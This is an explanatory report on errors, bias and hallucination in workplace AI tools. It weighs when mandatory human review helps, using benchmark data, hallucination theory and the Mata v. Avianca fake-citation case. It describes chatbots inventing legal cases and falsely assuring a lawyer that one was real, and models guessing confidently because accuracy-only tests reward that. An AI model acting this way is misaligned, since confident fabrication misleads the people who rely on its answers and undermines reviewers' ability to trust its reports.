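# Errors, bias and hallucination in workplace AI tools, and the case for human review

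## Errors, bias, hallucination and human review defined

Offices, law firms, hospitals and shops use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to write letters, summarise records, answer customers and sort job applications. Many of these tools are language models, AI systems trained to predict text, which can produce answers, drafts, summaries or code. A language model that also acts through software, for example by sending messages or changing files, is an agent. Other tools do not generate text, such as résumé scorers, which give each applicant a number, and face recognition systems, which compare a camera image with photographs on file. All of these tools sometimes go wrong, and the usual proposal is that a person should check the output before anyone relies on it. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of that proposal, observes that people see human review as protection against system error but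 have thought too little about what the review involves. How well a check protects against failure depends on the kind of failure and on when the checker can step in.

### Error, hallucination and bias

An error is any output that is wrong for the task, whatever the cause. Examples include a misspelled greeting, a strong applicant ranked at the bottom of a list, and a false match, where a face recognition system treats images of two people as images of one.

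A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as a special case of errors. Their examples of other errors include "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which is misspelled but makes no false claim about the world. Confidence is also part of the definition. NIST, the US government's standards agency, prefers the word "confabulation" and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, counts a wrong answer given with open doubt as an error rather than a hallucination. An abstention, where the tool declines to answer or says that it does not know, is not a hallucination either, although it may not help the person who asked.

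Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that an output can be called a hallucination only after specifying which reference counts as true and which source takes precedence in a conflict. They give the case of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark that as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge would mark it correct. In this report, the test is the source if the job supplies one or the model cites one, and real-world facts otherwise.

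A tool is biased when it systematically treats groups of people differently in ways that their relevant qualities do not explain. A common first measure is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Kaya and Bogers (2026) stress in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that this is only a rule of thumb.

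### Four hard cases

Imagine a résumé scorer that sorts 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, with 30% of each group qualified. It shortlists all 240 qualified people in A but only 36 of the 60 in B, and nobody unqualified. The scorer is right about 976 applicants out of 1,000, which most buyers would call excellent. Yet it selects 30% of one group and 18% of the other, a ratio of 0.6, and every one of its 24 mistakes falls on group B. That is bias, made up of errors, in a tool that predicts well on average. It is not hallucination, because a score states no fact. (If the tool also wrote "no management experience" beside a résumé that lists ten years of it, that sentence would be one.)

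If only 36 people in group B in this example held a licence that the job really requires, the shortlist and the ratio would stay the same, but the bias would be gone. For this reason Kaya and Bogers compare selection rates among qualified candidates only, which gives a ratio of 0.6 in the first version of the example and 1 in the second. People can then dispute what counts as qualified. NIST concedes that the right baseline for judging a disparity can be hard to establish, and concentrates on examples where someone ends up worse off than they would without AI. That test is narrower than the definition above, because a scorer that underrates women less than the recruiters it replaced did would still be biased but would not clearly fail the test.

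The second case is a real court decision cited for a claim it does not support. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, calls such an answer "misgrounded". Its example is the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a decision about police questioning. The statement was good law and the case exists, but the case does not support the statement, so the answer is a hallucination, and an error for any lawyer who needed an authority. Vendors have used the word more narrowly. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use it only for cases that do not exist. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which *Hallucination-Free?* accepts only in the sense that the links led to real documents. By that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*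 would count as hallucination-free. Misgrounded citations may also be more dangerous than invented ones, since a lawyer has to open the case and read it to find the error.

A model can reach a correct answer by guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday but names a date anyway, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If the guess is right, the output is true and has no source to contradict, so it is neither an error nor a hallucination. Some researchers would disagree. *HalluLens* (2025), another test, defines hallucination by consistency with the training data and the user's input, so a statement can be both true and hallucinated. Under either definition, a reviewer who checks the lucky date will correctly pass it but learn nothing about the next answer, because guessing can be detected only over many answers.

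In the last case, by contrast, a company cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30 but forgets to update its website. Its customer-service chatbot, which works from the old page, tells a customer the period is 60 days. The answer is an error because the customer asked about the policy in force, but it is not a hallucination because the source supports it. *HalluLens* likewise allows that an output can be factually wrong without being hallucinated. The scheme of Liu and colleagues permits using the current policy as the reference, and someone who did so would label the answer differently. The label matters less than the remedy, because a better model would still repeat the old page and a reviewer who compared the reply with that page would approve it.

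### Where the person stands

Human review means that a person examines a particular AI output and has the power to change or reject it. Human oversight is the wider set of arrangements by which people watch, check, correct or stop an AI system. Writers often describe the human as "in", "on", "over" or "out of" the loop, but they do not all mean the same things by these terms. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the terms with the causal question of whether the output would take effect if the person did nothing.

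Under approval, an output does not take effect until someone passes it, and Baum and Laux call that person's action a "gate". Under supervision, the output takes effect by default while someone watches who can stop or change it, and they call this a "switch". A well-known scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring steps, one where the computer acts if the human approves and one where the human has a limited time to veto. The screens might look almost identical, but under supervision a reviewer who does nothing lets the output through. The third arrangement is correction afterwards, when somebody complains or an audit finds a problem. Baum and Laux point out that intervening at this stage is aimed at future outputs. An office can still apologise and pay, but the decision has already had its effect. A check counts as correction only if the decision has already taken effect, however many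 hours have passed, so holding a batch of decisions for a Friday check does not count.

A letting agency might use a language model to answer tenants' emails. A tenant asks how much notice she must give, and the model writes one month, but her lease requires two.

- **Approval.** A clerk reads the draft before it goes. If he opens the lease, the tenant never sees the mistake, and the cost is a few minutes of his time, on this email and on all the correct ones. If he does not open it, the wrong answer goes out with his approval.
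- **Supervision.** Replies sit in the outbox for ten minutes and then leave. A supervisor can stop any of them, but she has forty on her screen and nothing marks this one as odd. It probably goes.
- **Correction on complaint.** The tenant gives a month's notice, signs for a new flat and then receives a bill for the extra month. If she complains, the agency can waive the bill and correct the other replies. If she just pays, the agency never finds out.

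Each arrangement has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest control, which decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Supervision needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Control based on aggregate results works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. Baum and Laux add that a person who clicks "approve" all day without judging anything provides no oversight, even though each decision needs their click to proceed.

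Bias is hard to detect in a single output because it is a property of many outputs together. A recruiter who reads one low-scored résumé from group B may find the score defensible, and she cannot see a ratio of 0.6 in any single résumé. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore separate real-time oversight, which can halt or change single outputs, from a systemic layer of oversight, which covers results over days or weeks. They give fairness between groups as an example of longer-term monitoring.

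### The argument for required review

Most calls for mandatory review rest on some version of the following argument, though few spell it out.

1. Deployed tools fail often enough, and harmfully enough, to matter.
2. Neither the tool nor an automatic check flags enough of the failures.
3. A human reviewer would catch enough of them.
4. Review costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all four premises hold, the deployer (the organisation that uses the tool in its work, as distinct from the company that built it) has good reason to require a person to approve output before it takes effect. The premises concern one tool in one job, so they can all be true of a legal research assistant but not of a tool that drafts meeting notes. The second premise is needed because a reliable automatic alarm would let people read only the flagged outputs. People tend to leave out the third, as in the argument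 "The tool makes mistakes, so a person should check it", which doesn't address whether people are good at checking.

The first three premises are, in a sense, only inputs to the fourth, because how often a tool fails, how many failures go unflagged, how many a reviewer finds and how much harm each failure does together determine what review is worth. Stating them separately is still useful because someone who doubts the conclusion can say which number she doubts. A bigger gap is that the argument compares review only with no review, so it does not show that the same money would do less good if the deployer spent it on a better tool or on checking a sample.

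A separate argument for human review is that someone must be answerable for a decision that affects another person, however seldom the tool is wrong. A rejected applicant can reasonably want a person to give her reasons and, if they are bad, to put things right. Software cannot pay damages or lose a licence. This argument is serious, but it supports less than people often think. It calls for a person or an organisation with real authority over the tool, but not obviously for someone who reads every output. A finance director answers for a company's accounts without adding up each column. Oversight can also provide accountability in form only, as when a reviewer has ninety seconds per file and no authority to reject any of them. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

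### What counts as evidence

The best evidence for the first premise comes from tests and audits with a known total number of cases. OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. These are old models and the questions are not office work, but the percentages are true rates because they include every question. Severity needs separate evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a made-up acronym is less serious than a made-up elevator weight limit.

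The SimpleQA figures also bear on the second premise, since an abstention is a warning from the tool itself. The model that abstained on half the questions gave far fewer wrong answers than the other model, but more than half of the answers it did give were wrong and carried no such warning. Trials of automatic checkers are also relevant to this premise.

Evidence on the third premise comes from experiments that test reviewers on planted errors and from comparisons in working organisations. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, and found that candidate lists were fairest by gender when recruiters looked through the AI recommendations before searching for themselves. The recruiters chose when to consult the recommendations, so the jobs being compared may have differed in other ways. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), however, argue in *AI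 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reading outputs alone, and that long use of such systems weakens the skills needed to check them. Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it did not flag, despite contrary evidence.

Assessing the fourth premise requires timings, wages and records of losses. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* notes that double-checking can use up the hours the tool saved. If it does, review may prevent real harm but leave little reason to use the tool.

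### Why incident lists give no failure rate

Much public discussion of AI failures starts from incidents: a lawyer sanctioned, a chatbot that promised a discount. Such cases prove that a kind of failure happens, and good reporting shows how. They cannot show how often. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three quantities, which one can write roughly as a product:

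recorded incidents = number of uses × harmful failures per use × share of those failures that reach the list

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. A list of incidents gives only the reported failures, and usually nobody outside the companies knows the number of uses. If a tool produced exactly twenty bad court filings in a year, that would be an alarming record if it was used for a thousand filings and a very good one if it was used for ten million. The number of reported failures can double because the tools got worse, people used them twice as much, or journalists became more interested.

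Only a small and uneven share of AI failures reaches incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then a database must pick up the report and find it within scope. If half of all cases passed each filter, fewer than 2% would pass all six. Sudden, dramatic, English-language cases pass most easily. Slow and diffuse ones, such as a credit model that penalises certain postcodes, mostly do not pass. The databases therefore probably overrepresent hallucination relative to bias, because an invented citation sits in a court file where an opponent has good reason to look for it, while the only tr ​ace of a biased scoring tool is the rejection emails.

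The databases also differ in how they count. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions, held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The OECD monitor sorts news stories automatically and can count one event as several if the articles about it appear more than four days apart. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. A single entry can also represent many cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched that database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented about 10,000 to 110,000 instances.

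*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the same database, therefore warns that accumulated reports tend to reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. This also affects rankings of companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent, but cautions that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI firms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that employees may hide their use of tools their employer has not approved, so workplace failures could be common but rarely reported.

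Mengesha and colleagues still consider the lists useful as a lower bound on total harm. To estimate a rate, they propose that analysts first choose a question of the form "among these users or uses, how many harmful events per year?" For example, an analyst could ask how many of the court filings that lawyers draft with a language model cite a case that does not exist. Databases can supply a minimum count of harmful events, but a rate also requires figures on use, and for most kinds of AI harm those figures either do not exist or are not public.

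## Why language models state falsehoods, and how often

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but none of the chatbots gave that answer or said it did not know. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Their explanation of such answers appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that training on text leads a model to fill gaps with plausible inventions, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward it for continuing to do so. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when the preprint came out, so this is partly a developer's account of its own product, but most of the argument is mathematics that others can check.

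### How training on text produces falsehoods

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, which lets it assign a probability to any string of words. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, for instance using people's ratings of its answers.

The errors start in pretraining, when the model learns from text that isn't labeled true or false. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of documents, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one that is missing from its training text. A pretrained model will still complete "Adam Kalai was born on" with a date, because a date usually follows those words.

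Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Imagine a pile that is half true statements from the training text and half random, plausible errors. Any language model can sort it: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. If V is the number of valid statements, they prove that

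error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration: the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the cutoff and their share of real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because scaling those probabilities up or down to close any gap would improve the model's predictions. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones misclassifies about half of them, and doubling that gives an error rate near 100%.

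"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how many facts are like this using Alan Turing's method for judging how much a sample has missed. Suppose a receptionist logs 1,000 visits, and 200 of them are by people who came only once. The chance that the next visitor is someone new is about one in five. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

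The "about" matters. With N training examples and K possible wrong answers to each question, the theorem guarantees, with 99% probability, that

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 364 wrong dates, 2/K subtracts half a percentage point. If N is 100 million and δ is zero, the next term subtracts another 1.5 points, leaving a floor of about 18%. If N is 1 million, that term subtracts nearly 12 points and the floor drops below 8%. The share of facts seen once therefore helps set a lower bound on the error rate but doesn't equal it. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random, that each can be written in only one way and that the training text contains no falsehoods. The authors expect messier conditions to raise the error, and they report that later experiments by other researchers largely support the relationship.

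Rare facts are only one cause of false statements. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The model processes the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in steps, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

The theory has more trouble explaining invented references, which have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Publications tend to appear in several places, such as authors' web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If they are right, the theorem about rare facts does not account for the kind of hallucination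 that lawyers and academics know best.

### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training reduces hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues think it would reduce it further if the field scored models differently. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that marking, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than an abstention, as it does for a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

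In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues show how this affects a simple remedy. They asked four models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first in the ordinary way and then with a consistency check, in which the model answered each question twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are the published accuracy minus the published net score (right minus wrong), so rounding may make them off by a percentage point.

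| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also removed 7 right ones. Most offices would accept that loss, though a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would not.

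The authors propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so abstaining is better. At 95% it earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, and at 90% it breaks even. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2). Ordinary accuracy marking is the case t = 0, where a wrong answer costs nothing.

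When the question included the penalty for a wrong answer, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. With the check, all four scored higher at every penalty than they did without it.

The experiment shows that accuracy rankings penalize at least one technique that works, but not how far this explains the hallucinations people meet at work. It doesn't show that developers rejected such techniques because of the rankings, or that new scoring would change how they train models, since nobody in the experiment trained a model under different rules. In its own summary, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The authors also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A clerk who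 asks about a lease won't add that each mistake loses nine points, although her employer could put a similar rule in the tool's standing instructions.

Some scoreboards have begun to give models credit for avoiding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine tests into an index that buyers use to compare models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on a test of factual recall now makes up 10% of the index, and avoiding wrong answers on the same test makes up another 5%.

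### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only in models fresh from pretraining, whose probabilities match those of their training text, and not in all language models, as several researchers have claimed. A system that used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The paper's theorem allows for this, because a model that makes no errors must have a large δ, the mismatch between its probabilities and those of its training text.

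The reply is correct, but nobody would pay for a tool that abstains from almost everything. A buyer wants to know how much useful output she must give up to avoid falsehoods. The preprint cites theoretical work on this trade-off, in which a model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid output or misses some valid output. More recently, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that for any error rate above zero, there are collections of abstract languages that an algorithm can generate at that error rate but no lower. Their result does not affect the reply, because their algorithm must output something at every step and cannot abstain.

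*Innovation* (2026) raises another objection, that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which the present account builds, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer account avoids this by dividing all plausible statements into valid ones and errors from the start, but it still assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. This assumption is reasonable for proving a minimum error rate, since false training text should only raise the rate. But the account does not cover answers that faithfully repeat a false source, such as the out-of-date refund page described earlier.

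I take the upshot to be practical.

Language models can in principle avoid hallucinating, but only by leaving some questions unanswered, and some questions will stay unanswerable however good models become. Deployers need to know how often a given model abstains when it should.

### Current error rates without web search

The most useful current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of what models can recall without documents or web search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, drew its questions from authoritative sources in law, health, business, software and other fields, and kept those that only an expert would be likely to answer. They instruct the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short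 ton. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. Two of the resulting measures matter here:

- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, rather than among all responses. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defined it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for the same model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of all answers. Under the proper definition, the model failed to answer 46 questions in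 100 correctly and gave a wrong answer to 88% of those, or about 40. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 in the same article.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, has 3,000 questions and ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 79 correctly and about 79 − 67 = 12 wrongly. The remaining 9 or so were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) That is much higher than the share of its definite answers that were wrong, which was only about 13%.

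The two numbers bear on different premises of the argument for review. The 12 wrong answers per 100 questions measure how often the tool fails. The 57% is the share of failures that carry no warning, so more than half of Fable 5.2's failures on these questions would look to a reader just like its correct answers.

Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the list, so it gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. But its net score was no higher than 64, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. An office that can easily look up the missing answers may well prefer it, but an office that needs an answer to nearly every question and has people to check them may not.

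A scoring rule can reflect that preference through its penalty for wrong answers. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each, which suits a model that answers only when it is at least 50% confident. With a nine-point penalty, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per 100 questions, which is worse than the zero it would get by abstaining every time. The test's instructions included no such penalty, and the model might have abstained more if they had.

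A model can have a low hallucination rate without being very capable. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test. OpenAI's summary of the preprint uses a question in Māori to explain how this can happen. A model that has learned no Māori can easily abstain, while one that has learned a little must judge whether it has learned enough to answer.

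Scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. A model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. Less than a year later the best score on the same version was 44. (Version 1.1 dropped the questions that had become too easy and added others, so its scores are not comparable with these.)

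Hallucination rates have been less steady. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the older version, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If accuracy had gone from 55% to 59%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from about 41 per 100 questions to about 21. In the same period, the rate for Anthropic's Opus 5 rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

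Fable 5.1 is another example of this. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. That works out to 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score did not change. With a penalty of nine points per wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would have scored about 14 points lower than Fable 5. Whether an upgrade helps an office can therefore depend on how much harm a wrong answer does there.

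### What search and supplied documents change

Most office tools can use retrieval instead of relying on the model's recall. Software searches the web or the company's own files and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from those. A rare fact, such as a tenant's notice period, may appear in a single lease, but if that lease is in the prompt, the model only has to copy the number. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites several studies in which search reduced hallucination.

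A model that searches for sources can still go wrong at each step. It may search for the wrong thing. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model needs some knowledge of context and acronyms to search well, and a model that took PGGB for an investment fund would presumably search for a fund. The search may also find nothing useful, in which case training the model to score well on accuracy still encourages guessing. If it does find the right page, the model may take a figure from the wrong row or drop an exception. It may also add a claim of its own and cite the page as the source, which produces the misgrounded citations found in tests of legal research tools. Finally, the page itself may be wrong, and the answer will then be wrong even if the model reads the page correctly.

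Retrieval reduces outright fabrication, but a larger share of the remaining errors come with a real source, which makes them harder to catch.

GDP.pdf, a test by the company Surge AI, measures how well models work from supplied documents, using 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages. Artificial Analysis runs each task five times without web search. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. The other attempts did not necessarily contain hallucinations, because an answer also fails if it leaves something out. Each task has about 13 criteria, and a model that met each one 91% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 in only about 29% of attempts. The test can also miss hallucinations. The model that grades the answers is given one criterion at a time and never the source document, so an invented detail that no criterion covers would pass.

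### Carrying a test result over to an office

A closer measure of ordinary use would be the share of real conversations, with search switched on, in which the answer contains a false statement. Developers have the logs needed to calculate this across all their users. But the figure would average together students, programmers and people planning holidays, so the rate in a particular office might be very different.

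A tool's error rate can vary several-fold with the mix of questions alone. Suppose a tool gets 1% of common questions wrong and 40% of rare ones. A benefits office that asks it 950 common questions and 50 rare ones will get about 30 wrong answers, or 3%. An office that asks 500 of each will get 205, or more than 20%, from the same tool. The questions in AA-Omniscience were chosen to be hard, so its figure of 12 wrong answers in 100 may be far too high for the first office and too low for the second. Jackson and colleagues caution against applying their model comparisons to other settings or to questions of different difficulty.

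The tests also count each wrong answer equally, however serious, and their scores do not reflect whether a colleague would have caught the mistake before it did damage.

An office can estimate its own error rate by checking a random sample of its AI tool's answers against an authoritative source, such as the relevant lease or policy. The sample has to be fairly large. Even if 200 sampled answers contain no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. For an office that generates 1,000 answers a week, that would be about 15 wrong answers weekly.

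## Fabricated citations and facts in professional documents

Lawyers, consultants and police forces already have someone whose job is to check a document before it goes out. Their failures are therefore evidence about whether a human reviewer would catch enough of the errors, which is the third premise of the argument for review. Law has by far the best records of such failures, because courts publish their reasons when they catch a false citation.

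### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. Schwartz usually worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine".

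The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), reproduces the prompts Schwartz typed into ChatGPT. The first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for filing a lawsuit. Later prompts asked for "specific holdings", then for "more cases". Schwartz did not ask during this research whether courts had ruled the other way. ChatGPT supplied what he had asked for, and six of the decisions cited in the brief did not exist.

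The fabricated cases looked real at a glance. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a docket number, three named judges and a page reference in the Federal Reporter, the standard series of US appeal decisions. But the docket number and page reference belonged to two other cases, and one of the judges sat on a different court. The text began as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who had missed a flight because of overbooking. It cited other cases, some invented and some real but irrelevant. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

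Two lawyers could have stopped the brief. Schwartz wrote it, but he was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks by looking up the cases. Their reply listed seven decisions they could not locate. LoDuca forwarded it to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and guessed that the missing cases were unpublished or hard to access. At some point he had searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. When the judge ordered copies of the decisions, the two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, without saying where they came from.

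Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It said yes, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit implied that he had asked before relying on the cases in court, and people often repeat this version, in which he checked and was deceived. His second said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer would be worthless. Castel treated the conflict as evidence of bad faith.

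No matter when he asked the chatbot about *Varghese*, the answer could not have settled anything, because the system that had made up the case was also making up the answer, without consulting a law report. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested might have worked better if he had asked twice for the facts of the case and compared the answers. A yes-or-no question about a case the chatbot had just described was unlikely to produce a contradiction.

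A search on a free website would have exposed the fabricated cases in minutes, and Schwartz testified that he knew such sites existed. Castel noted that even without a search, anyone who read the opening passages of *Varghese* would have seen that it made no sense. Schwartz did not check the cases because he did not believe the tool could invent one. LoDuca trusted Schwartz's work, so he did not check them either.

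Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. When the lawyers' defence counsel drafted a brief about the affair, the first version listed three of the fake cases as authorities, but counsel caught and corrected the error.

### What the count of court decisions measures

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main list of later cases. According to Vaquill, a legal software vendor, the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

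Charlotin's list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, grew very fast in 2025 and has grown steadily since. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 17 May 2026 the list had 1,455. Charlotin added about five cases a day from December to May, and about the same from May to October. The steady rate could mean that lawyers and litigants have become more careful while using the tools more, but it could equally mean that judges no longer write about every fake citation, or that Charlotin can only add cases so quickly.

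Charlotin includes cases where a court has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where the court discussed AI use without confirming it. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) uses a broader rule, which gives a different total. It counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones and reached 100 for the UK in October. Charlotin has a commercial interest in the problem because he offers a reference checker built from his data, but anyone can read the decisions he lists.

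Like other incident lists, this one gives no failure rate. It also leaves out every fake citation caught before filing, because judges never write about those. The list therefore cannot show what share of fake citations lawyers catch.

### Which filers get caught

Most of the US cases on the list involve people who represented themselves. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis of the list as it stood in October 2025, found 160 such cases (about 58%) and 114 involving lawyers or their staff. People representing themselves had no lawyer to check the chatbot's output before it reached the court. Someone without legal training can find out whether a decision exists, but may struggle to tell whether it supports the argument.

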